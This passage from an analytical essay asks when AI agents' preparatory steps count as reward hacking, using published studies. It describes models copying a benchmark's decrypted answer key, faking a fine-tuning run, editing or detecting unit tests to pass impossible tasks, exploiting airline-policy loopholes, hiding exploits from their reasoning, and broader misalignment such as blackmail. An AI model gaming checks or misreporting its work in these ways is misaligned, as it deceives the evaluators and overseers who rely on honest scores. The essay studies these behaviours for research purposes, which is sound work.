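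According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a security problem, because it had not restricted the model's searches. This is consistent with its decision to correct the score, because what the model was allowed to do is a separate question from what the score was supposed to measure. BrowseComp's stated purpose, quoted in the system card, is "measuring the ability for agents to browse the web", and an answer copied from the key is poor evidence of that ability. Confirming the answer afterwards with a web search adds little evidence, since checking a known answer is much easier than finding an unknown one.

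The four readings of intent therefore lead to different conclusions. The behaviour departs from any plan Anthropic is likely to have pictured, and from what Anthropic would have wanted from the score if fully informed. It arguably stays within the permitted means, although the benchmark's makers had protected the answers, which suggests they did not want test-takers to read them. Whether it achieved the intended outcome depends on whether that outcome was a correct answer or a valid measurement.

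Anthropic probably had a view that it did not state. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, it already blocked some sources and had a model review the records of its runs for answers taken from pages that discussed the test. Staff checked the flagged cases and marked confirmed ones wrong. So Anthropic generally thought such answers should not count, even if nobody had foreseen this way of getting them. It is much less clear whether it also had a view about what the model should do after hundreds of failed searches.

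### When did preparation become setup?

The BrowseComp runs went through a series of steps, and most of them earned nothing by themselves. If taking the answers from the key counts as an exploit, the question is which of the earlier steps were setup. Comparing how each step helps the two plans gives a possible boundary:

| Step | Use in finding the answer by research | Use in getting it from the key |
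|---|---|---|
| Searching the web for the answer | Direct | None, though failure prompted the change of plan |
| Suspecting that the question is from a test | Some, since a test question may be unanswerable on purpose | Needed |
| Identifying the benchmark | Little | Needed |
| Looking for a readable copy of the protected answers | None | Needed |
| Recovering the answers | None | Needed |

The long search was legitimate preparation. The suspicion was too, at least at first, because the model also considered that the question might be testing whether it could admit defeat. Identifying the benchmark is harder to classify, since a person stuck on a strange question might reasonably look up where it came from, and nobody had told the model not to. Looking for a copy of the protected answers is the earliest step that is useful only for the exploit, so it is the most defensible place to draw the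 line. An evaluator who wanted to prevent the behaviour might still prefer to act sooner, when the model starts going through a list of benchmarks.

The reward condition is also less certain than it looks. The Decoder reports that the model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed because it could not read the file or get access to it, so only 2 of 18 attempts succeeded. In four of the failures, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. Whether trying the strategy raised the expected score depends on how often the model would have found the answers by continuing to search, which these counts do not show. If the strategy lowered the expected score, these steps would not be exploit setup under the definition, however clearly they departed from what Anthropic wanted.

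### Are later fixes evidence of earlier intent?

When designers have left no record of their intent, an evaluator might look at what they did after discovering the behaviour. If they changed the rules to prevent it, perhaps they had never wanted it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) use later changes in a similar way in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They collected 32 real sets of rules, in areas such as finance, healthcare and air travel, in which people had found loopholes that an institution later closed. They removed the amendments and turned the original rules into simulated environments. A language model that had not been told to look for loopholes proposed strategies for doing well under the rules, and another model simulated the consequences and scored them.

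After reinforcement learning, the model's strategies matched 61.25 per cent of the amendments, averaged over the 32 environments, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies matched at least one amendment. A strategy matches an amendment if it uses the weakness that the amendment closes. The model that ran the simulations also judged the matches, and it agreed with the final human label on 93 of 100 sample pairs.

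This is good evidence that training on a reward leads models to weaknesses that institutions later chose to fix. Liu and colleagues also describe the strategies as "defeating regulatory intent", which is a stronger claim. Their example of drug patents shows what it would take to support it. Under the Hatch–Waxman Act, a US law of 1984 on generic drugs, a brand-name company could obtain several 30-month delays to a competitor's approval. The trained model found this weakness first, and it then found others that correspond to later reforms:

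| Practice | Response | What the response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Several 30-month delays | Congress limited them to one per generic application in 2003 | What a later Congress wanted |
| Paying a competitor to delay its generic drug | The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that antitrust law can apply | How a court read a different law |
| Moving patients to a slightly changed drug to keep generics out | Bills proposed in 2025, not passed as of 2026 | What some legislators want |

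None of these responses comes from the legislators who wrote the 1984 law. The Congress of 2003 may have restored what those legislators meant, or it may have struck a new balance between drug companies and patients. The bills are a harder problem for anyone who treats amendments as proof of intent, because moving patients to a changed drug would be legitimate now and become an exploit on the day a bill passed, even though the original legislators' intentions would be the same.

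A patch can also forbid more or less than the designers object to. Someone who saw only the simple fix for Camera Dropbox, which ends the episode when something blocks the camera, would conclude that the designers objected to blocking the camera, when they actually objected to the second box. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite error when they let training run for 100 rounds and automatically added a patch after each successful exploit. Many patches covered only the visible form of a strategy, and later strategies complied with the wording of these patches while using the same weakness.

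The lack of a patch is weak evidence too. Designers may leave a loophole open because closing it isn't worthwhile or they haven't noticed it. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8 per cent of the strategies for the historical rules matched no amendment. These could be undiscovered loopholes or acceptable uses of the rules, and we can't tell which from the history of amendments.

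A fix is better evidence of what the designers meant when the same people make it soon afterwards and apply a standard they already held. Anthropic's correction of its BrowseComp score is fairly strong evidence, because it came a month after the original results and resembled what the company already did for another benchmark. A reform passed by different legislators nearly twenty years after the original law is much weaker evidence of what the first legislators meant.

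### What changes when designers say what they want?

Designers can avoid much of this guesswork by stating in advance whether an exploit is acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study as finding that these models became misaligned more broadly, for example cooperating with malicious actors and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training rewards only a narrow kind of cheating. In a technique called inoculation prompting, a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) described the cheating as acceptable. This largely prevented the broader misalignment, although the model still cheated.

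Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that correct solutions would fail. The standard prompt described two ways to exploit the grader but neither allowed nor forbade them. One permissive version told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Another asked it to exploit the grader whenever possible, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and called doing so "helpful, aligned behavior".

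They trained five models under each condition and tested them in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to exploit the grader without permission had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that learned to exploit it with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

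Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission earlier, before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit the grader, its misalignment scores were higher than without the documents, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. A general belief that exploits are acceptable did not have the same effect as a direct statement about the task. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too few to override an association between cheating and bad behaviour that the model had learned from its original training text.

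Other researchers have not found the same benefit from permission. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compared six prompts, from ones that forbade exploits to one that requested them. The model, Olmo-7B, learned to exploit the grader under all six, fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The highest rates of misalignment in the blackmail and framing tests came with permissive prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. The researchers ran each prompt only once, on a much smaller model than Jose and Stastny's, so the result is weak evidence against the effect, though it suggests the effect may not hold for every model and training set-up.

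The evidence on prohibition is more consistent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on 1,461 programming tasks under five prompts that ranged from requesting exploits to prohibiting them. They graded the work with both the exploitable grader that supplied the reward and a strict one that the models could not fool in the same ways. In all four models, the pass rate on the exploitable grader rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prohibition delayed the exploits and made them less common, but did not prevent them. Models trained under a prohibition often left the exploit out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the techniques as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

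A clear statement of the designers' intent settles how to classify the behaviour but doesn't necessarily change it. If the designers prohibit an exploit, nobody can argue that they were silent about it. But the exploit still earns more reward, so training still reinforces it.

Permission can also make legitimate what would otherwise be an exploit. If the designers wanted a correct solution, a program that takes advantage of a weakness in the grader is an exploit, but the same program with the same reward is legitimate if they asked for such weaknesses. Permission would also turn an earlier step, such as studying the grader to find its weak points, from exploit setup into legitimate preparation. The experiments did not test this directly, because the exploits studied took place within a single submission. The permitted behaviour is still called "reward hacking" in the experiments, which makes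 sense as a name for a type of program, but the term no longer applies under the designer-intent definition.

A request to find weaknesses in one grader doesn't authorise a model to disable a monitoring system elsewhere. Even when a developer does permit an exploit, they may not want it. A developer who uses inoculation prompting may request exploits only to limit the harm from those that training will reinforce anyway. Whether a model that complies is exploiting its reward or following instructions depends on whether designer intent means what the developer privately wants or what the developer has told the model. The definition covers wishes that nobody wrote down, which favours the private wish, but a model that did exactly what its prompt requested would then count as exploiting its reward.

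## Whose intent counts when sources of intent conflict?

A developer who requests an exploit but privately dislikes it is one party with two conflicting wishes. Many tasks involve several parties, and the definition then has to specify whose intent a step must depart from. At least five can matter:

- The author of the rules wrote the instructions or policy the agent works under.
- The author of the grader decided which results earn reward.
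- The laboratory chose to train or test the model on that reward.
- The deploying company put the model to work for its customers or staff.
- The user asked for something in a particular conversation.

One person can fill several of these roles. A researcher who builds a gridworld usually writes the rules and the reward and runs the training. But a laboratory may train a customer-service agent in an environment that someone else wrote, and the agent may then work for a company whose customers want things the company doesn't want to give them.

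### Training-reward exploitation and task gaming

The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that researchers use "reward hacking" for two phenomena that violate different people's intent. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model gets high reward in training through behaviour that its developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that a user gave it in a prompt, violating that user's intent.

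The post uses an example of task gaming from the evaluation organisation METR. METR asked models to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a finished reference model and add random noise to its weights, so that it would look as if training had taken place.

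Exploiting a flawed training reward and cheating on a task often coincide, because training may reward the cheating. But a model can also learn to flatter people because its training rewards flattery too highly. That violates the developers' intent, although a user who enjoys the flattery may have no complaint. A model that cheats on a task has not necessarily learned to do so from a flawed reward, since researchers have produced task gaming in models whose training labels were all correct.

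This matters for exploit setup because the reward condition involves a score, and the intent condition must refer to the person whose score it is. If o1-preview had first searched the disk for the reference model, the search would have been setup for a better run time, which was the score in METR's task. But it might not have affected the reward o1-preview received in its own training.

The distinction helps when one person writes the prompt. In a deployed system, "the user" can mean the company that wrote the standing instructions or the customer asking for help, and the two can want different things.

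### The airline upgrade

*τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer-service agents, which talk to simulated customers and make changes in a database. In its airline part, the agent works under a written policy. One rule is that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another lets every booking, including basic economy, "change cabin without changing the flights" if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The customer pays the difference if the new cabin costs more and gets a refund if it costs less. Both rules were already in *τ-bench* (2024), the original version.

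Claude Opus 4.5 combined them. In one scenario, a distressed customer wanted to move a basic economy booking by two days. According to the reasoning printed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the post that launched the model in November 2025, the model noted that it could not change the flights and then noticed that it could change the cabin. Its plan had two steps:

1. Upgrade the booking to economy or business, which the policy allows.
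2. Change the flights, which the policy allows for any booking that is not basic economy.

The benchmark gave credit only for a refusal, so it scored the run as a failure. In the launch post, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and said the run failed because the benchmark's designers had not anticipated it. Anthropic added that getting around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

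Anthropic took a more critical view of the same upgrade in the model's system card, also from November 2025. It described the behaviour as exploiting loopholes in a way that conflicted with the policies' "apparent intent", and as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reported a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification.

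The phrase "without changing the flights" in the cabin rule could mean that passengers may change cabin and keep their flights, or that they may change cabin only if they keep their flights. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls the phrase ambiguous in scope. In an airline task the paper describes, the customer wants a nonstop flight on the same day and will pay for an upgrade if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy. The answer key lists an upgrade followed by a flight change as the correct actions.

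The benchmark's answer keys have therefore supported both views, though possibly in different versions, since its owner has revised the airline tasks. All three models in the study found the route. GPT-5 and a Mistral model treated it as allowed, but Kimi-K2-Thinking declined to help because it decided that the ban on changing flights still applied after an upgrade.

### Does the upgrade depart from intent?

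The upgrade is the preparatory step. It doesn't move the customer to a new flight, but it makes the move possible. Whether it departs from intent depends on the reading of "departs" and also on why the airline has the rule. An airline might want basic economy bookings never to change, so that it knows early who will be on each flight. Or it might want customers to pay a higher fare for the right to change. The verdicts on the upgrade are:

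| Reading | The airline wants these bookings never to change | The airline wants customers to pay for flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pictured plan | Departs, since the grader's author pictured a refusal | Departs, for the same reason |
| Permitted means | Complies with the rules as written | Complies with the rules as written |
| Intended outcome | Departs | Complies |
| Informed wishes | Departs | Complies, if the customer keeps the upgrade |

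The last entry has a condition because the model sometimes planned to move the customer back to basic economy after the flight change. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $200 and an economy ticket costs $260. The customer pays $60 for the upgrade, changes flights, and gets the $60 back after the downgrade. If the new flight costs the same as the old one, the customer has changed an unchangeable ticket at no net cost. An airline that sells flexibility would welcome the upgrade if the customer kept it, but would object if the plan ended with the downgrade.

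The airline is fictional, so nobody can ask it which purpose it had. A language model plays the customer. The benchmark's designers wrote the airline's policy, and they may have wanted only a rule that would test whether agents can refuse.

The case is clearer under the reward condition. The grader rewarded refusal, so the upgrade lowered the model's score and can't be exploit setup against that grader, whatever the airline intended. It is either a mistake or good work that went unrewarded. If the reward had been the customer's rating of the conversation, the upgrade would probably have raised it, and whether it counted as exploit setup would then depend on the airline's intent.

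Training on the original grader would also have taught a model to refuse, which a laboratory that agreed with the launch post would not have wanted. In that case, the refusal would be the exploit under the blog post's definition of misspecified-reward exploitation, even though it follows the policy.

### Stating the purpose and correcting the scores

When Anthropic reworded the policy to specify that the aim was to prevent any path to modification, not only direct modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Unlike the models that Hu and colleagues trained under a prohibition, this one gained nothing from the loophole, since the airline test involved no training and the model lost points for the upgrade. It was most likely trying to help the customer within the rules as it understood them. The clearer wording is weak evidence of what the original authors meant, because other people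 added it later.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and reported scores on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The correction fixed several faults in how tasks were set up and graded, including the loopholes, so finding loopholes can't be assumed to account for all 17.7 points. The table shows how much a score can depend on the answer key. Claude Opus 4.1 was 7 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and half a point ahead on the corrected ones. Anthropic advised against using the airline part to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

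### How common are conflicts?

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports similar known issues in the grading or specification of 24 of its 50 tasks. Some answer keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, or to issue certificates to customers who don't qualify. Other tasks have ambiguous descriptions, or dates in the past that make the request impossible.

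Princeton uses the remaining 26 tasks for its main results. The highest accuracy on its leaderboard is 58.8 per cent on the full set and 83.1 per cent on the smaller one, though part of that difference may be because the faulty tasks were also harder.

Some mismatches are mistakes rather than conflicts of intent, such as an answer key that contains a value of the wrong data type. A key that requires a cancellation the policy forbids is harder to interpret, because its author may have made an error or may have thought the cancellation was justified. Suppose an agent looks up a booking in order to cancel it against the policy and collect the reward. The lookup is exploit setup if the policy reflects the intent that counts, and legitimate preparation if the answer key does, though the same people may have written both.

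Benchmark owners do correct such conflicts when they learn of them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the airline tasks from an audit by Amazon and from Anthropic, among others. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 of its tasks in May. In one, the instructions had asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests accepted only Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. The maintainers resolved the conflict in favor of the instructions by rewriting the task to use PostgreSQL throughout.

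### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests which source of intent a model follows when two conflict. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, so that they contradict the written specification. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for the range from 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

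The "one-off" version of each task has one test with a wrong expected value. The "conflicting" version has two tests that require different results for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both. Each version has 103 tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and 349 based on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one could pass the altered SWE-bench tests.

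In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues prompted models to put the specification first, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. The models could still read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times. The researchers counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

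Some models edited the tests before submitting their code, which is a clear case of setting up an exploit. Others wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test, or that counted a test's calls and changed its answer on the second one. GPT-5 once created a type of object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, GPT-5's rate was 1 per cent and o3's was 33 per cent. The loosest prompt asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests under this prompt did half of what it was asked, and calling that cheating assumes that the specification takes priority over the tests. The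 assumption is reasonable, but only the stricter prompts stated it, so the case for calling a pass cheating is strongest under those prompts.

The effect was smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 54 to 66 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55. An option to end the task by flagging it for a human helped more with OpenAI's models, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Many of the OpenAI models' cheats therefore seem to have come from having no accepted way to stop, rather than from a settled preference for passing the tests over following the specification.

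Researchers still use the benchmark. *EPISTEME* (2026) ran two open-weight models on its 206 LiveCodeBench tasks, and likewise treats reporting the faulty test as the right response. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding tasks, which it runs once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that asks the model to report infeasible tasks and incorrect tests. Anthropic published the first two rows below, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a later system card, gives the other two:

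| Model | Hack rate with minimal instructions | Hack rate when asked to report problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Assuming the tasks stayed comparable, the rates have fallen a good deal, but Claude Mythos Preview hacked one task in five even when explicitly asked to report problems.

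Results on ordinary benchmarks have moved less steadily. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking in runs that passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. They confirmed it on 24 per cent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, then 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 11 per cent for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The test set-ups varied, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics, office work and other fields besides coding, found that frontier models were still highly prone to cheat in ways that violated the expectations set by their assignments.

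### Four rules for settling conflicts

An evaluator could settle conflicts by ranking the parties, by following the written text, by following the purpose behind it, or by accepting that some cases have no answer. Applied to three of the conflicts above, these rules give the following verdicts:

| Rule | Upgrading the cabin to change the flight | Cancelling a flight against the policy, as the answer key requires | Passing an impossible test under the strictest prompt |
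|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the deploying company first | Depends on what the airline wanted | Departs | Departs |
| Follow the written instructions | Complies, unless the cabin rule also bars later changes | Departs | Departs |
| Follow the purpose | Depends on why the airline has the rule | Probably departs | Departs |
| Give no verdict on unresolved conflicts | No verdict | No verdict | Departs, because the prompt resolves the conflict |

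Ranking the parties' intentions works best when each party has a clear view and the views differ. If a customer wants a refund and the company forbids it, one of them has to take priority. A developer who wants to discourage exploit setup in training would naturally put the laboratory first, since it selects the reward and answers for the model. But a laboratory mostly wants a customer-service agent to follow the deploying company's rules, so the company's intent often decides anyway.

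Ranking the parties cannot settle a conflict within one party's intent, such as between two clauses of the same policy or between the two Anthropic documents. It can also produce verdicts few people would accept. If only the company's intent counted, an agent that won a customer's confidence to mislead them would be doing legitimate preparation whenever the company approved.

An advantage of written text is that both the agent and the evaluator can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a rule based on written text in its tests of hacking skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly ban it. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs.

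The text still leaves room for disagreement. UK AISI found that models often described such actions as allowed, and it considers genuine misunderstanding a possible reason. A strict textual rule also permits anything the wording doesn't prohibit. Under that rule, the airline's policy would allow an agent to cancel a basic economy booking and make a new one, and the agent would do nothing wrong by looking for such gaps. The designer-intent definition was supposed to fix this same weakness in reward functions.

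Following the purpose closes these gaps, and Anthropic's experience with the clearer policy suggests that models can respect a purpose once someone states it. If nobody has stated one, whoever applies the rule must supply it. In one ImpossibleBench task, the specification said to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the code to prefer it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as preserving backward compatibility, so that old programs would keep working. Software maintainers often want that, and a second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether Claude invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

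The remaining option is to withhold the verdict, as Princeton in effect does by leaving out the 24 faulty tasks. Luo and colleagues offer a more graduated version. They treat a pass as legitimate by default and call it unearned if there is evidence that the agent didn't solve the intended task. They call it a violation only if there is further evidence that the agent used a specific mechanism to get round the evaluation, did so knowingly (unless the act was deceptive in itself), and affected or meant to affect its grade. An evaluator could call a disputed result unearned and take away its reward without labelling every step leading to it as exploit setup.

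The four rules can work together. A declared ranking, like the one in ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt, should come first, because the parties have already settled the matter. Clear text comes next, with a stated purpose used to close its loopholes. If a conflict remains, as it does for the airline upgrade under the original policy, it is fairest to give no verdict, and a developer should keep the task out of training until someone has repaired it. Somebody has to notice the conflict first, and the two airline rules had been in the benchmark for more than a year before Anthropic reported what a model could do by combining them.

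## Can the reward be treated as evidence of intent?

When there are no clear instructions, an evaluator can't treat a high reward as proof that the designers intended an action, even though somebody chose the reward, presumably for a purpose. A step counts as exploit setup only if it raises the return and also departs from the designers' intent. If a high reward proved intent, no rewarded action could depart from it, so no step could count as exploit setup. The second box in Camera Dropbox, for example, would count as intended simply because it earns a point.

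The reward is the agent's main clue to the task. An agent that starts on a grid with two boxes and a hole has little other reason to think that anyone wants a box in the hole. If it treated the reward as showing nothing about intent, it wouldn't know what the task was, so it couldn't recognise which actions were legitimate preparation to advance it.

So the reward has to count as evidence that can mislead. The question is how much weight to give it, and in which situations.

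### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. Her reward covers the lawns and dirt paths she expects, but the robot then comes across lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into the lava.

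The method begins with how Alice came to write her reward. She pictured an environment, *M*, and looked for a reward that would make the robot behave well there. Let *w* be a reward she could write and *r* the true reward. *V*(*w*; *r*, *M*) is then the expected return, measured by *r*, of a robot that tries to maximise *w* in *M*. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is:

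Pr(*w* | *r*, *M*) = exp(β*V*(*w*; *r*, *M*)) / *Z*(*r*, *M*).

*Z* adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how good she is at choosing. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks one of the best rewards available.

This formula is the likelihood. Bayes' rule reverses it to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate true reward once we have seen what Alice wrote:

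Pr(*r* | *w*, *M*) ∝ Pr(*w* | *r*, *M*) × Pr(*r*).

Pr(*r*) is the prior, the probability the candidate had before anyone saw the written reward.

The written reward affects the result only through the behaviour it produces in the environment Alice pictured. That environment contains no lava, so a true reward with a penalty of 10 for lava has the same likelihood as one with no penalty. After seeing Alice's reward, the robot is as unsure about lava as it was before.

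The method also works when designers deliberately choose a reward that differs from their goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a grasping reward that combines the gripper's distance from an object, contact with it and the object's height. The designer cares only about how reliably the robot picks the object up. Someone who took the reward literally would conclude that the designer also values a gripper hovering nearby. Under inverse reward design, the reward is evidence only that the behaviour it produces is probably good.

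### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the true reward penalised and the simulated designer had not considered.

They built four versions. In the simplest, the robot could identify lava directly, but its written reward gave lava an arbitrary weight. A second version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed about every cell in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, so a robot that relied on the first would head for the lava.

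In the other two versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, in a pattern that depended on the terrain, but no label for lava. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and turned these values into a reward either by fitting a function to 1,000 examples or by training a classifier that recognised only those three types.

A robot that knows the posterior but maximises expected reward is not cautious, because it acts on the average of the candidate rewards and ignores how much they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample candidates and value each cell by the candidate that gave it the lowest value. Because a reward has no natural zero, they measured each candidate's values against the typical terrain the robot would have met in training.

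The cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier. For the literal robot, the classifier had a fair chance of mislabelling at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the classifier's labels, not directly on the 50 numbers.

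The result shows that an agent can avoid some consequences of a bad reward without knowing what its designer wanted. The robot avoided lava because Alice's reward contained no reliable information about it, not because the robot worked out that she dislikes lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

### One box or two?

We can do the same calculation for a simplified version of Camera Dropbox. Suppose the designer wants either one box in the hole (intent A) or as many as possible (intent B), each with a prior probability of 0.5. The designer could reward every box (a per-box reward) or only the first (a once-only reward). We leave out the small penalty for each step.

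First suppose the designer pictured a grid with only one box. Both rewards lead the agent to push it in, and that result is equally good under either intent. The designer is then as likely to write the per-box reward under A as under B, so seeing that reward leaves the probability of each intent at 0.5.

Now suppose the designer pictured two boxes and foresaw that an agent could score twice. The rewards now produce different behaviour:

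| Reward written | What the agent does | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-box | Puts two boxes in | 0 | 2 |
| Once-only | Puts one box in | 1 | 1 |

With a rationality parameter of 2, the probabilities of writing the per-box reward are:

Pr(per-box | A) = *e*⁰ / (*e*⁰ + *e*²) = 0.119

Pr(per-box | B) = *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*²) = 0.881

Since the priors are equal, the posterior probability of B is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.119) = 0.881. An evaluator who sees the per-box reward should think that the designer probably wanted both boxes in, so a push that prepares for the second box is probably legitimate, though there is still a 0.119 chance that it is exploit setup. This reasoning avoids the circularity because it treats a high reward as evidence, but not proof, that the designer intended an action.

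The same reward is strong evidence of intent in one case and no evidence in the other, depending only on what the designer had considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". But that inference is sound only if the speaker has looked at all the apples. Likewise, the fact that a designer didn't write the once-only reward is evidence of what they intended only if they had thought about the second box.

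### Beyond the cases designers considered

Setting up an exploit usually leads into situations the designers did not consider, where their reward is weakest as evidence of intent. Recent mathematical work supports this. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only in situations the base policy reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the worst true reward compatible with such a correlation. In situations the base policy never reaches, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad without violating the correlation.

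For a policy that stays within the visited states and actions, they prove a minimum for how much its true reward improves on the base policy's:

improvement ≥ ρ*g* − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

Here ρ is the correlation, *g* is the policy's gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its pattern of visits differs from the base policy's. Gains in proxy and true reward are both measured in standard deviations. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the policy gains 1 on the proxy. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 5, the guarantee is only that the true reward falls by no more than 1.23. The same gain in proxy reward is therefore much weaker evidence of success when the policy has moved further from the base policy.

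The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language model training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but this relationship breaks down as outputs become less like those the reward was built on. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small mathematical example where training on human feedback lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

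Leaving something out of a reward also does not show that the designers are indifferent to it, since almost every practical reward is incomplete. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a score with a limited number of dimensions must put too little effort into the qualities the score omits.

### How much information does a reward contain?

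*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures in bits how much a written reward reveals about the true one. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the two-box example, the designer's choice of reward provides 0.47 bits on average about whether they hold intent A or B. If they pictured only one box, the choice provides no information about their intent.

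The paper deals with rewards that depend only on outcomes, and with an agent capable enough to maximise them fully. Its main theorem gives the least information a written reward must contain for such an agent to achieve an acceptable true value *v*:

information ≥ (1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))].

*u* is roughly the true value the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. *a* is the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach, which is the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to rank many outcomes correctly, roughly 1/*a* of them in total.

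Suppose *v* is 0.5, *u* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then 2.33 bits, so the reward needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easily achievable. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their pessimism therefore depends on acceptable outcomes being extremely rare, which they illustrate but do not measure.

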